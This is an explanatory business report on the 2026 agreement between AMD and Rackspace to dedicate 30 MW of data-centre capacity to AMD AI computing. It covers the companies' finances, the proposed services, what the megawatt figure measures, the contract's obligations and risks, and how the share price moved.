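# The AMD and Rackspace agreement to deploy 30 MW of AI computing

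## AMD, Rackspace and what a megawatt of AI computing means

On 16 June 2026 the American chipmaker AMD and the cloud company Rackspace Technology announced an agreement to install AI computing equipment in Rackspace's data centres. They plan to start with 30 megawatts (MW), a measure of electrical power rather than the number of chips, installed in phases from late 2026 through 2028. In their joint release (Rackspace, 2026), the companies listed two kinds of AMD processor: Instinct GPUs (the MI355X, the MI350P and future successors), which do the heavy arithmetic of AI, and EPYC CPUs, which are general-purpose server processors. They intend the capacity for organisations whose data or operations are regulated, and say that healthcare providers have shown early interest. The deployment is still only planned. Each installation needs its own authorisation, and when the companies signed the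 agreement, they had yet to settle some prices and find outside financing.

### Rackspace

Rackspace began in 1996, when Richard Yoo, who had dropped out of Trinity University in San Antonio, Texas, started selling internet access to former classmates from a garage. The business soon turned to hosting, which means running customers' websites and software on its own servers. In a customer story published by AMD, Rackspace vice president Bryan Litchford says the early clients were small businesses of the dotcom years. He says the company changed course in the mid-2010s and began helping customers use the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google alongside its own.

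The two segments in Rackspace's accounts follow from that history. In private cloud, it runs servers dedicated to one customer, in data centres it operates (30 of them, according to AMD). In public cloud, it resells capacity on Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, and charges for setting up and managing it.

Rackspace (2026) reported 2025 revenue of $2,686 million, down 2% from the previous year, and a net loss of $226 million. Before central costs, public cloud made an operating profit of $68 million on revenue of $1,696 million, a margin of 4%, while private cloud made $252 million on $990 million, a margin of about 25%. Running its own AI machines is much closer to Rackspace's private cloud business than to reselling public cloud, which is presumably a good part of the deal's appeal.

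Resale has also become a less secure business. Public-cloud revenue fell 17.2% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Kearing (2026), in *Rackspace Technology Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*, partly because some large customers had stopped buying through Rackspace and signed directly with the cloud owners. Private-cloud revenue shrank by 6% in 2025, but Rackspace (2026) reported growth of 5% for the second quarter of 2026, and growth was 4.2% in the third. The third-quarter growth came from upfront fees for moving the hospital group AdventHealth onto Rackspace's systems, and such fees do not recur every quarter. Rackspace has cut its private-cloud forecast for 2026, partly because it is reserving data-centre space for AI equipment.

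The private-equity firm Apollo Global Management has been Rackspace's dominant shareholder for a decade. It agreed in August 2016 to buy the company for $32 a share, a 38% premium, according to Fortune's *Apollo Global Is Taking Rackspace Private in a $4.3 Billion Deal* (2016). Rackspace returned to the stock market in 2020, but Apollo kept a majority. The ownership filings collected in *Apollo Management Holdings GP, LLC 13D and 13G filings for Rackspace Technology* put its holding at 129.6 million shares, or 52.0%, on 31 March 2026. The same number of shares had made up 53.2% three months earlier, when Rackspace had fewer shares outstanding. Issuing about ten million more shares to other investors would take Apollo below half, so its majority may not have lasted to the end of the year.

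Rackspace's turn to AI is recent, at least in how it presents itself. Gajen Kandiah became chief executive in September 2025. In February 2026 the company described itself as a "hybrid cloud and AI solutions company", hybrid meaning a mixture of private and public clouds. By May it was calling itself a "global enterprise AI infrastructure and solutions provider". On 10 June, six days before the AMD announcement, a committee of its board approved cutting about 15% of the staff, roughly 750 people, mostly in public cloud, to move resources into AI services for large organisations. In July Rackspace (2026) announced that Palantir, a maker of data-analysis software, had named it a preferred partner for regulated and government-controlled markets. In November Rackspace was still reporting its revenue under private cloud and public cloud, with no separate line for AI.

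Rackspace's argument for turning to AI extends its case for private cloud. Its *Form 10-K* (2026), the company's annual report to the US securities regulator, gives several reasons why some software never moves to the big public clouds. Some organisations must keep health or financial data under their own control. Rewriting old in-house programs can cost more than the move would save. The big clouds also charge customers to take their data out. Rackspace expects the same organisations to want their AI close to that data, under the same controls. This is plausible, though Rackspace sells private cloud and would benefit if it were true.

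### AMD

AMD, based in Santa Clara, California, designs processors and is the main challenger to Nvidia, the dominant supplier of AI chips. Its data-centre revenue rose 97% to a record $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026). That was 64% of AMD's total revenue, up from 47% a year earlier.

The $8.5 billion covers CPUs as well as GPUs, so it doesn't measure how much of Nvidia's market AMD has taken. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, told analysts that server sales to cloud companies and to enterprises had both more than doubled. She attributed much of the cloud companies' demand for EPYC CPUs to AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks.

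AMD is much larger than Rackspace. Its data-centre revenue in those three months was more than three times Rackspace's revenue for all of 2025. The two companies already had close ties. Litchford says that AMD processors powered over 95% of the computing Rackspace had bought in the previous three years, as many as 10,000 servers, and he counts the largest American hospital networks among the customers. Those servers run on EPYC CPUs. The 2026 agreement mainly adds GPUs and a commitment to sell the combination jointly.

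### GPUs, CPUs and a hospital's X-rays

Suppose a hospital wants software that checks each new chest X-ray and warns the radiologist if a lung may have collapsed. Engineers first train a model on many old X-rays that doctors have already labeled. After each batch, they adjust the model's internal numbers slightly so that its guesses improve. Training can occupy many processors for days or weeks. Once the model is good enough, the hospital uses it on new patients' X-rays. Running a trained model to get an answer is called inference. A single X-ray takes very little computing, but requests arrive day and night, and a doctor is waiting for each result.

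Both jobs consist largely of multiplications that do not depend on one another. A GPU (graphics processing unit) has thousands of small arithmetic units, so it can do many of these multiplications at once. A CPU (central processing unit) has far fewer but more versatile units, which suit work done in steps with decisions along the way. In the hospital, CPUs would fetch the image from the archive, check that the person requesting it has permission to see it, and write the result into the patient's record. The GPU would analyze the image. AMD and Rackspace plan to use both kinds of chip for this reason, and describe sending each workload to the processor that suits it.

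The hospital could buy the machines, but they are expensive and need specialists to run them. With GPU-as-a-service, it instead pays for GPU capacity on equipment that the provider owns or leases. In the most basic form, called bare metal, the hospital rents a whole physical server for its sole use, with none of the provider's software on it, and its own engineers install and run everything.

When they first described their plans in May 2026, Rackspace (2026) and AMD proposed four services, which differ mostly in how much of this work the customer keeps:

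| Proposed service | What the hospital would do | What Rackspace would do |
|---|---|---|
| Bare Metal AMD Instinct | Install and run all the software | Supply dedicated GPU servers |
| Inference as a Service | Bring its own model and engineers | Supply GPUs with tools for running and adjusting models, and support the hardware |
| Enterprise Inference Engine | Supply its data and use the answers | Run the software that answers requests, and take responsibility for its speed and availability |
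| Enterprise AI Cloud | Use the finished system | Assemble and operate everything, from the chips to the AI agents |

Rackspace calls the fuller services "governed", meaning that the AI runs under set controls on who may see which data, with records an auditor can check and one operator answerable for the whole system. If a patient's scan leaks or the warning system fails overnight, a hospital has to explain what happened, which is easier with one supplier than with several.

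The companies presented the partnership as a reversal of the usual arrangement, in which a customer rents GPUs by the hour and handles integration and security alone. That description fits the two fuller services in the table but fits the other two much less well, since a hospital that rents bare metal still does most of that work itself, even if its supplier is more attentive. How much the project differs from ordinary GPU rental will therefore depend on how the 30 MW is divided among the four services, which the companies did not say in June.

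### What the 30 megawatts measure

A megawatt is a million watts, a measure of how fast electricity is used. An average American home draws a little over one kilowatt, averaged over a year, so 30 MW of computing at full load would use as much electricity as roughly 25,000 homes.

Data-centre operators measure capacity in power because a room's fixed electrical supply and cooling limit how many machines it can hold, often before the floor is full. "We buy a five-to-10-megawatt room or half a data center," Litchford says of how Rackspace acquires space. At that size, the 30 MW AMD plan would need three to six rooms, which Rackspace could spread over several sites.

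An amount of power is also easier to commit to than a number of chips. The agreement runs through 2028 and covers successors to the present Instinct GPUs, so the companies could not have specified in June 2026 how many processors of each type it would involve. Rackspace could reserve the electricity and leave the choice of chips for later.

Megawatts are a poor measure of how much computing a customer gets. Newer GPUs generally do more work for the same electricity, so 30 MW of equipment from 2028 should do considerably more work than 30 MW from 2026. The type of chip also matters, because CPUs and GPUs do different kinds of work.

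The 30 MW figure is also ambiguous because it could mean the power for the computers alone or for the whole building. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a server comes out as heat, and the fans, pumps and chillers that remove it need electricity too. Transformers and backup batteries lose some more. Engineers measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the power entering the building divided by the power reaching the computers. At an illustrative PUE of 1.3, a building with 30 MW of computers would need 39 MW. If 30 MW is instead the supply to the whole building, the computers would get about 23 MW, and customers would get nearly a quarter less computing than 30 MW of computers would provide.

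AMD and Rackspace did not define the 30 MW figure in their June release. Their phrases "footprint dedicated to AMD-based compute deployments" and "dedicated AMD compute" suggest that it more likely means power for the machines than power for the building.

The same capacity figure can also describe any of several stages. Rackspace can reserve 10 MW in a building before any servers arrive, then install machines that draw 10 MW, which can stand idle until a customer pays for them. Utilisation is the share of installed capacity that customers pay for. The 30 MW announced in June is at the first of these stages.

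### From the May memorandum to the June agreement

On 7 May 2026, Rackspace and AMD announced a memorandum of understanding, a document that records what two parties hope to agree. They stated that it was not "a binding commitment by either party to complete any specific transaction" and that talks were still preliminary. The announcement listed the four services and outlined a system of Instinct GPUs and EPYC CPUs that Rackspace would manage. It did not specify megawatts, dates or GPU models. In the trade press, Salivio (2026) reported the next day in *Rackspace and AMD unveil enterprise AI cloud tie-up* that the memorandum was not a binding commercial agreement.

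Forty days later, on 16 June, the companies announced that they had signed a "definitive agreement", the business term for a contract as opposed to a statement of intent. The 30 MW figure, the period from late 2026 through 2028 and the names MI355X and MI350P first appeared in this announcement. Salivio (2026), in *Rackspace, AMD to deploy 30 MW AI cloud for enterprises*, correctly described the arrangement as formalising the memorandum, but the headline's "to deploy" is firmer than the companies' own wording. In the cautionary notes to their release, they called the contract a "commercial framework" and warned that they might not deploy the 30 MW "in full or at all".

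By November, Rackspace planned to deploy about 17 MW of AMD computing by the end of 2027, according to Kearing's report on the company's third-quarter earnings call. That would leave about 13 MW, more than two-fifths of the 30 MW total, for 2028.

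## What supporters and doubters say about the agreement

Gajen Kandiah, Rackspace's chief executive, supports the agreement by arguing that hospitals, banks and public bodies can now get good models and processors fairly easily, but have difficulty later with running the system every day, keeping its data in the right country and showing an auditor how it reached a decision. In *What It Takes to Run Enterprise AI in Production*, he concluded that such customers are choosing an operator rather than buying hardware. In the June release from AMD (2026), he contrasted a single operator with "a collection of vendors each owning a piece", and promised one accountable partner "from silicon to outcomes".

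Under Kandiah's approach, a hospital whose X-ray software slows to a crawl makes one call, whether the fault lies in the chips, the network, the program that runs the AI model or the link to the image archive. If four companies supplied those parts, each could blame another while the radiologist waited. Kandiah also told investors in May that when one part fits badly with the rest, the cost of each token (a fragment of text that a language model processes) rises sharply (*Q1 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

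Mark Marino, Rackspace's finance chief, says the winners will own the outcome, not the GPUs. Anyone with enough capital can buy GPUs and rent them out, so competition should push the rental price towards cost. A company that also runs the system can charge for that work. Rackspace's accounts fit this reasoning, since it earns far better margins on the private clouds it operates than on the public clouds it resells.

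### The evidence for a single operator

Rackspace's best evidence is its hospital work. It hosts AdventHealth's patient records, which run on software from Epic, and Kandiah ranks that installation among the top five Epic systems in the world. On Rackspace's product page, *Governed enterprise AI infrastructure with AMD*, Zafar Chaudry of Seattle Children's Hospital praises a guaranteed uptime of 99.999%, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. But keeping a records system online is a different job from keeping GPUs busy and AI models responsive, so this experience only partly applies to the AMD agreement.

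Kandiah also has an example of what he means by an "outcome", from Rackspace's first joint sale with Palantir. The customer, an American maker of solar tracking equipment, had been taking 16.5 days to turn an inquiry into a signed quote. Rackspace put engineers inside the company to set up new AI workflows, and Kandiah told investors that this had cut the time by 94%, to about one day. The result is impressive if it holds up, though the customer is a manufacturer rather than a hospital or a bank. It also has little to do with AMD. When Kevin McVeigh, a UBS analyst, asked how the two partnerships fitted together, Kandiah replied that the Palantir work was "somewhat independent of what compute platform it runs on".

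In November, Rackspace (2026) published a survey with the firm HFS Research in which only a third of enterprises had got the value they expected from AI. The two firms listed fragmented accountability among the main barriers, along with unpredictable costs and gaps in governance. Rackspace sells a service meant to fix fragmented accountability, so it had an interest in that finding. Even if accurate, the survey is better evidence that having too many suppliers causes problems than that switching to one would solve them.

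The slogan "silicon to outcomes" also suggests more than Rackspace offers, which is to answer for the platform's availability, scaling and performance. Rackspace would be responsible if the X-ray software went offline. If the software stayed online but missed a collapsed lung, nothing in Rackspace's descriptions of its services would make it answerable. Nor can a hospital hand over its duties to patients by signing a hosting contract. Rackspace also relies on other vendors, including VMware, Palantir, Uniphore, Rubrik, Dell and AMD, so it can respond to a fault at night but cannot rewrite VMware's code. Having one company to hold to a contract is still worth paying for.

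### What each of the four offerings leaves to the customer

Enterprise AI Cloud is the offering closest to Kandiah's pitch. Rackspace would run the servers and VMware Cloud Foundation 9, the software that divides them among programs and enforces rules on where data may be stored. Palantir's tools would manage the data, and Uniphore's would run AI agents. Rackspace also plans to station its engineers with the customer after launch to keep the system working. The customer would still decide what to use AI for, who may see which records and whether to act on the AI's answers.

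The Enterprise Inference Engine is a narrower service. Its software takes in requests, runs a model on them and returns answers. Kandiah calls it "context-aware". A language model does not remember earlier requests by itself, so the surrounding software has to store past exchanges and documents, select the relevant parts and give them to the model with each new question. A doctor could then ask a follow-up about a patient without explaining the case again. The stored context is sensitive, which makes the promised audit records more important. Rackspace would sign a service-level agreement (SLA), a contractual promise about things like availability. An SLA usually entitles the customer to compensation if the provider breaks it.

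Inference as a Service leaves much more of the work to the customer, who brings the model, the engineers and the orchestration software that splits up jobs and sends them to machines. Rackspace would supply dedicated processors, hardware support, and tools for running models and fine-tuning them (training them a little further on the customer's own data). For this service, Rackspace offers service-level objectives rather than a service-level agreement (SLA). An objective is normally a target, and the provider may owe nothing for missing it. A buyer seeking accountability would want the contract to spell out that difference.

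Kandiah describes Bare Metal AMD Instinct as "unmanaged". The customer would run nearly everything beyond the servers themselves. Some customers want this, as they may have rules against sharing a machine with other customers or need response times that do not vary with other customers' workloads. Kandiah suggests using Bare Metal AMD Instinct for training as well as inference, which seems to conflict with his forecast that training "will largely sit with specialized providers".

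### The mix of chips, and what AMD gains

Dan McNamara, who runs AMD's computing and enterprise AI business, said in the June release that customers need "the right mix of accelerated and general-purpose compute for each workload", which in practice means GPUs and CPUs together. Kandiah likewise argues that the largest models need GPUs but that small language models, older kinds of machine learning and document search often run more cheaply on CPUs.

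For example, a doctor might ask about a patient's past reactions to a drug. Software would first turn the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and then search the patient's notes for passages with similar embeddings. A small model might remove details the doctor doesn't need, and a large model would summarize the rest. Only this last step clearly needs a GPU. Kandiah says the saving from dividing the work this way is "material at production scale", but he gives no figure.

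The argument is a sound reason to combine CPUs and GPUs, but not to buy both from AMD. Any cloud provider can pair Nvidia GPUs with AMD or Intel CPUs. Nvidia also makes CPUs and builds them into its GB300 systems. Rackspace has agreed to run those systems for the AI cloud company Together AI, as Kearing reported in November.

AMD is unlikely to have made the agreement for the immediate revenue. Rackspace expected its first deployment to cost $50 million to $100 million, according to Quartr's *Rackspace (RXT) Investor update summary* (2026), and some of that would go to other suppliers. AMD's data-centre division brings in about $92 million a day.

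A mid-sized provider can give AMD access to customers who would not otherwise have considered its GPUs, and that access is probably worth more to AMD than the first order of chips. The trade publication DataCenterNews described the relationship as a route into managed enterprise environments while businesses are looking for alternatives in AI hardware. A hospital that builds its own system has to choose a chip, and its engineers have probably learned on Nvidia's software, CUDA. If it chose AMD, they would have to use AMD's counterpart, ROCm. If the hospital buys a finished service instead, Rackspace chooses the chip and handles ROCm. AMD and Rackspace have also agreed to assign staff to find and pursue customers together, which gives AMD a sales force that already knows hospitals.

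Brendan Burke, a semiconductor analyst, reached a similar view in Futurum Group's *Can AMD and Rackspace Scale Sovereign AI Inference?* (2026). He argued that the deal moves AMD from supplying parts to underpinning a whole platform. He also cited his firm's survey, in which 35.4% of people who make decisions about computing planned to deploy both Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 and AMD's Helios, which suggests that many buyers are willing to mix suppliers. However, both are rack-sized systems, and AMD and Rackspace named neither in June. Futurum does research and advisory work for many technology companies, and disclosed that it used AI to help produce the article.

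AMD also carries some of the risk. The contract commits it to buy some unsold capacity, up to a cap, and in return gives it a right of first refusal over some sales. In May, Kandiah described AMD to investors as an "investment-grade counterparty co-invested in our success". Rating agencies consider investment-grade companies unlikely to default.

Investment commentators have made larger claims. MarketBeat's *Rackspace’s AI Land Grab* (2026) said that the partnership "instantly validates AMD's mid-tier cloud penetration" and gives Rackspace a "high-margin, verifiable revenue pipeline". But one agreement with a company that already used AMD's server CPUs is weak evidence that other mid-sized clouds will follow. Calling the revenue verifiable in June was premature because the companies had not yet agreed on some of the prices.

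### The case for caution

Doubters say that a framework agreement is not revenue, and their best support comes from Rackspace's own 8-K, the form on which American companies report major events to the securities regulator. Rackspace wrote there that it could give no assurance that it would deploy the planned amounts on time, "or at all", and that the deployments "will require Rackspace to obtain additional financing". Boardroom Alpha, a company that tracks corporate filings, carries the text.

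American companies attach cautions like these to almost every forecast, partly because doing so gives them some legal protection if the forecast is wrong. "Or at all" is therefore weak evidence that Rackspace expects to fail. The specific conditions matter more, above all the need for outside money. When McVeigh asked in May what remained to be done, Kandiah said "we still need to get the financing locked down". The companies signed in June with that condition still in place. Yet on the day of signing, Rackspace added an editor's note to Kandiah's article calling the plan "a committed deployment", which is much stronger than its wording to the regulator.

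Rackspace's debt makes the need for financing harder to dismiss. Insider Monkey's *Rackspace’s Nvidia Partnership Sparks Early Rally*, another piece of investment commentary, put the debt at $2.8 billion in September. That is roughly four times the company's stock market value on 9 November, which was about $693 million according to Sanders (2026), in *Rackspace Technology (NASDAQ:RXT) Announces Earnings Results*. Kearing reported that operating profit, on a measure that leaves out some costs, rose by 12% in the third quarter, but the loss per share widened from five cents to six because interest costs had risen by more. AI machines are expensive and earn nothing until customers pay for them, so a company with this much debt has little room for a slow start. Supporters reply that Rackspace can use data centres it already has, and that the full 30 MW could bring in $450 million to $600 million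 a year.

Competition may be the hardest objection to answer. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already sell AI services to hospitals, banks and governments. They sign the contracts that American health-privacy law requires of companies handling patient data, and let customers choose which region to store it in. They offer a wide choice of models and have far more money than Rackspace. A hospital that keeps its records in one of those clouds might find it simpler to add an AI service there than to bring in another operator. Some of Rackspace's large customers have left its resale business to deal with the big clouds directly.

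Those departures are weaker evidence than they seem, because a customer who drops a reseller doesn't necessarily want to run its own systems. Kandiah can point to his Epic installation, one of the largest anywhere, which runs on Rackspace's private cloud rather than a big public one. Rackspace can also succeed without beating Amazon, because it needs only enough customers to fill 30 MW, a modest target for a company with long-standing hospital clients. But it still has to show that enough of them will pay extra for a single operator when their existing cloud provider offers something adequate.

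The companies' promise of openness also deserves some doubt. Rackspace advertises an architecture that "avoids single-vendor lock-in" on its product page, and AMD does give buyers an alternative to Nvidia. But a hospital that lets Rackspace run everything and store the accumulated context of its AI system may come to depend on Rackspace instead and find it hard to leave.

Kandiah calls AMD the "anchor" partner for AI computing, but Rackspace also works with Nvidia. It joined Nvidia's programme for cloud partners in September, and its agreement with Together AI uses Nvidia chips. This is sensible, since some customers will insist on Nvidia, but it weakens the idea that Rackspace's AI business depends on anything distinctive about AMD's hardware.

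### How the share price moved

Investors' opinion of Rackspace changed sharply during 2026. The shares jumped after the May memorandum and again on 16 June. MarketBeat reported later in June that they had risen by over 600% since the start of the year, and by 21% at one point right after the agreement was announced. They lost most of that 21% gain the same day, closing up 5.08% on 16 June, according to FinancialContent's price page, *Rackspace Technology, Inc*.

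Rackspace's shares fell by more than 29% during trading on 9 July. The company had just lowered its forecast for the year and announced that it would sell up to $250 million of new shares, partly to pay for GPUs, according to Quartr's *Rackspace (RXT) Guidance summary* (2026). New shares reduce each existing share's portion of the company. The later prices in this table come from Byerly's *Rackspace Technology (NASDAQ:RXT) Shares Down 4%* (2026) and from Sanders.

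| Date in 2026 | Share price | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15 June | $5.91 at the close | Last trading day before the agreement |
| 16 June | $6.21 at the close | AMD and Rackspace announce the agreement |
| 20 August | $3.25 at the close | Six weeks after the announcement of the share sale |
| 6 November | $2.53 at the close | Last trading day before third-quarter results |
| 9 November | $2.72 at midday | Rackspace publishes third-quarter results |

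By midday on 9 November, the shares had fallen 56% from their value on the day of the agreement. Sanders counted two analysts who rated the stock, one advising investors to hold and the other to sell. Their average target price was nonetheless $4.00, well above the market price.

The rise and fall in Rackspace's share price reflect investors' views of the whole company, including its shrinking resale business and its debt, and not only of the AMD deal. The July fall does bear on the deal, because investors learned that shareholders might have to help pay for the equipment. The debt also makes the share price move more when investors change their estimate of the company's value. In early November, the debt and the shares together came to about $3.5 billion. If investors had decided that the whole business was worth 5% more, or $175 million, and the value of the debt had stayed the same, the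 shares would have risen by about a quarter.

Short-term trading makes it harder to tell from the share price what investors think of the agreement. On 16 June about 82 million Rackspace shares changed hands, equal to roughly two-thirds of the shares that Apollo, the majority owner, did not hold in March. Many of those buyers and sellers were probably betting on the price over the next few hours rather than on hospital demand in 2028. Sales by insiders can also be misleading. Kandiah sold almost 499,000 shares in September at $3.21 each, but under a plan arranged in advance, to cover tax on shares he had received as pay.

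Rackspace's share price can show that investors became much less optimistic about the company between June and November, but not whether the AMD machines will arrive, how well they will work or whether anyone will rent them.

Supporters and doubters disagree about what the contract obliges AMD and Rackspace to do, what the hardware can do, whether Rackspace can pay for it, and who will use it.

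## What the contract obliges each company to do

The main public account of the contract is Rackspace's *Form 8-K* (2026), which the company filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 16 June. The contract is titled "GPU-as-a-Service Agreement - Master Terms and Conditions", and a subsidiary, Rackspace US, Inc., signed it with AMD. Master terms are standing rules that two companies settle once, so that they can place individual orders later without renegotiating everything. Rackspace reported no deployment agreed under these terms in June.

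### The space Rackspace must reserve

Rackspace's main duty is to "dedicate, maintain and make available" 30 MW of capacity (rooms, power and cooling) in its data centres exclusively for AMD products. Rackspace did not report a minimum number of AMD chips it must buy, or a promise by AMD to supply them at a set price or by a set date. Other manufacturers will build the chips into finished servers, and Rackspace warned that their delivery times could delay a deployment.

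The exclusivity covers only the 30 MW, so Rackspace can run Nvidia machines elsewhere in its data centres. It plans to do so for Together AI from 2027, according to The Datatech Times' *Rackspace and Together AI sign multiyear inference infrastructure deal* (2026). When Rackspace joined Nvidia's partner programme in September, it advertised Nvidia computing for regulated and government-controlled work, the same market it is pursuing with AMD.

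Even within the 30 MW, the exclusivity applies only where AMD's products are "fit for purpose". Suppose a hospital's X-ray program runs on Nvidia's CUDA software and nobody has adapted it to AMD's ROCm. Rackspace could argue that AMD's GPUs are unfit for that job and put Nvidia machines in the reserved room. AMD could reply that an engineer can adapt the program in a few weeks, or that Rackspace should put the Nvidia machines somewhere else. Rackspace did not say in the 8-K who would decide. If the exception were easy to invoke, the exclusivity would be worth much less to AMD.

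The duty also depends on "certain financing, operational, and legal conditions", which Rackspace did not list. In the cautionary notes of their June press release, AMD and Rackspace wrote that any outside loan must be on terms acceptable to Rackspace "in its sole discretion", words that Rackspace left out of the corresponding sentence in the 8-K. If the contract has similar wording, Rackspace could turn down a loan it thought too expensive and not buy the machines, without breaking the contract.

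Rackspace says it "has agreed" to dedicate the 30 MW, but that the two companies "intend" to begin in late 2026 and install the rest through 2028. "Intend" is a weaker commitment, so missing the 2028 date would not obviously break the contract.

Rackspace plans no significant new construction, according to Quartr, so any space it reserves for AMD is unavailable to private-cloud customers even before the machines arrive.

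BFA Law, a firm that represents shareholders, has publicised a lawsuit alleging that Rackspace misled investors by not telling them that its AI plans would take capacity from parts of the business that were already earning revenue. On 9 July, Rackspace lowered its 2026 revenue forecast by $150 million, but only $25 million of that was for private cloud. Rackspace later gave reserved AI space as one reason for a further cut to its private-cloud forecast. This shows that the AI plans did affect existing business, but does not establish that managers hid the effect from investors.

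### AMD may decline any deployment

Before each deployment, the two companies must agree on its price, its length and what Rackspace calls "financial parameters". AMD has no duty to accept any of these terms, so it could decline to bring a project under the contract even if Rackspace had found a customer, space for the equipment and a lender.

Rackspace could presumably install the AMD machines even if AMD did not accept the deployment. Nothing in the 8-K suggests that Rackspace needs AMD's permission to buy AMD's products from a server maker, and those machines might well count towards the 30 MW. But AMD promises to buy unsold capacity only from deployments it accepts.

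AMD can therefore choose which risks to take. It could accept a deployment for which a hospital group has already signed a long contract, since AMD would probably never have to pay. It could decline one that Rackspace wants to build before finding customers, even though Rackspace would need the protection far more. AMD has reasons to be generous, because if it refuses, it might lose a sale and would annoy Rackspace, and AMD wants Rackspace to recruit customers. Still, Rackspace cannot assume that the promise covers all 30 MW.

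### The promise to buy unsold capacity

Once AMD has accepted a deployment, it must buy the capacity that Rackspace cannot sell, up to a cap set for that deployment. Suppose a deployment has 1,000 GPUs and AMD's cap is 300. If customers rent 600, 400 are left over. AMD must buy the capacity of 300 of those, and the other 100 sit idle.

The table extends the example, and all its numbers are invented. In it, AMD pays the same rent as everyone else, $1,000 a month for each GPU.

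| GPUs rented by customers | GPUs bought by AMD | GPUs standing idle | Rackspace's monthly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 0 | $1,000,000 |
| 600 | 300 | 100 | $900,000 |
| 300 | 300 | 400 | $600,000 |
| 0 | 300 | 700 | $300,000 |

If the deployment cost Rackspace $800,000 a month in loan payments, electricity and staff, it would need to rent out 800 GPUs to cover its costs. With AMD as a buyer of last resort, 500 would be enough. AMD's promise helps most when a deployment is moderately successful, but it would not prevent a loss if very few customers wanted the GPUs.

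Rackspace disclosed neither the size of the cap nor the price AMD would pay, so the real protection could be much better or worse than in this example. A price fixed at the start would also protect Rackspace against a fall in GPU rents, at least on the capacity AMD buys, but paying the market rate at the time would not.

Rackspace calls the limit an "aggregate cap", which may mean a total for the whole life of a deployment rather than a monthly limit. For example, if the cap were 900 GPU-years over three years and 400 GPUs were unsold throughout, AMD would buy the time on all 400 in each of the first two years, leaving only 100 GPU-years for the third. A yearly limit of 300 GPUs would leave the same total idle, but under the aggregate cap all of it would fall in the final year, when the chips are oldest and probably hardest to rent.

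AMD's duty to buy also depends on Rackspace meeting requirements for delivery and availability. The promise protects Rackspace against a shortage of customers, but AMD may not have to buy anything if the machines arrive late or keep breaking down.

### The right of first refusal

In return, AMD received the right to take the capacity before Rackspace sells GPU services to anyone else below a certain price.

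Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the threshold is $2.00 per GPU per hour, and a chain of clinics offers $1.70 for 200 GPUs. Rackspace must first offer those GPUs to AMD, and can accept the clinics' offer only if AMD declines. If the clinics offered $2.10 instead, Rackspace could accept without going to AMD first.

The holder of such a right usually has to match the outside offer. Rackspace did not disclose whether AMD must do so, but AMD would probably pay $1.70 in this case. Rackspace would then earn the same amount whoever took the GPUs, but it would lose the clinics as a customer, and perhaps the chance to sell them a fuller service later. New suppliers often win business with an introductory discount, which is harder to offer when another company can take the goods instead. Rackspace acknowledged in the 8-K that the right "may affect the Company's flexibility in selling capacity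 to third parties".

AMD could want this right for two reasons. Its engineers need GPUs to test and improve ROCm, and it would be glad to rent them cheaply. It also has an interest in keeping rental prices up, because cloud companies will pay less for a GPU that earns them less. If Rackspace rented out Instinct GPUs at very low prices, other clouds might demand similarly low prices from AMD's other partners.

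AMD's right applies to GPU capacity, but the 30 MW can include CPUs. In November, Kearing reported that Rackspace will supply the software company Blacksmith with servers built on EPYC CPUs, under a contract expected to be worth $230 million. As the 8-K is worded, AMD's right would not cover those servers, however low the price.

### Who bears the risk, and why a lender would care

The terms divide the possible losses roughly as follows.

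| What could go wrong | Who bears most of the loss |
|---|---|
| Rackspace cannot borrow on acceptable terms | Rackspace, which has reserved space that earns nothing; AMD loses chip sales |
| Server makers deliver late | Rackspace |
| Too few customers for a deployment AMD accepted | AMD up to the cap, then Rackspace |
| Too few customers for a deployment AMD declined | Rackspace |
| The machines often fail | Rackspace |
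| Newer chips make the machines less valuable | Rackspace, and its lenders if it cannot repay them |

Rackspace carries most of the risk, as the owner or lessee of machines usually does. But AMD shares the risk that Rackspace will buy expensive equipment and find too few customers, which is probably what worries lenders most.

A bank lending money for GPUs wants to know where the repayments will come from. Rackspace is heavily indebted, and used GPUs are poor security because they lose value quickly. In the invented example, AMD's promise means Rackspace must rent out only 500 GPUs instead of 800, and AMD, which makes up the difference, has a much stronger credit rating than Rackspace. A lender might therefore offer a larger loan or a lower interest rate. Rackspace could also assign AMD's payments to the lender as security, if the contract permits it.

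Rackspace needs a loan to build a deployment, and a lender will want to see AMD's acceptance before lending. But AMD may want to know that the money is available before it accepts. Companies usually solve this problem by signing all the documents together, with each one conditional on the others. The master terms signed in June were of limited use to a lender by themselves because they did not yet oblige AMD to pay for anything.

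### Ending a deployment

The agreement has no fixed end date. It lasts until every deployment under it has expired or ended. Either company can end an individual deployment in any of these cases:

- the other company commits a serious breach and fails to put it right
- the other company becomes insolvent
- the deployment has not started operating by an agreed final date
- service falls short in certain specified ways

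These rights apply to the "affected deployment", so problems at one data centre would not automatically end a project at another. Rackspace did not mention a right for either company to leave a deployment without cause.

The final date may be the most important of these terms in practice. Suppose a deployment must be running by the end of 2027 and the servers arrive in February 2028. Unless the contract excuses supplier delays, AMD could withdraw even though Rackspace had done nothing wrong. Rackspace would then own the machines, or owe money on them, with no buyer of last resort. In November, Kandiah warned that financing, supplier deliveries and data centre readiness could affect the schedule.

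The right to withdraw on insolvency also matters to lenders. If Rackspace went bankrupt, AMD could try to withdraw just when Rackspace's lenders would especially want its payments to continue. American bankruptcy law often prevents companies from enforcing such clauses, and lenders to large projects commonly negotiate a right to step in and keep a contract in force. Rackspace did not report whether AMD had agreed to such a right.

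### Whether anyone has promised 30 MW

MarketBeat described the June agreement that followed the May memorandum as a "definitive, monetizable contract". It is definitive, but calling it monetizable is premature because Rackspace earns nothing from the master terms until the companies agree on a deployment, or until Rackspace installs machines and finds customers by itself.

Rackspace's phrase from June, "a committed deployment", is also too strong. The contract is binding, but it does not oblige the companies to install 30 MW, because Rackspace committed only space, with conditions. If Rackspace failed to find acceptable financing and AMD accepted no deployments, the 30 MW would never be installed, and on the terms Rackspace described, neither company would clearly have broken the contract. Rackspace would have a much weaker case if it had the money and AMD's chips suited the work, but it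 gave the reserved rooms to Nvidia machines anyway.

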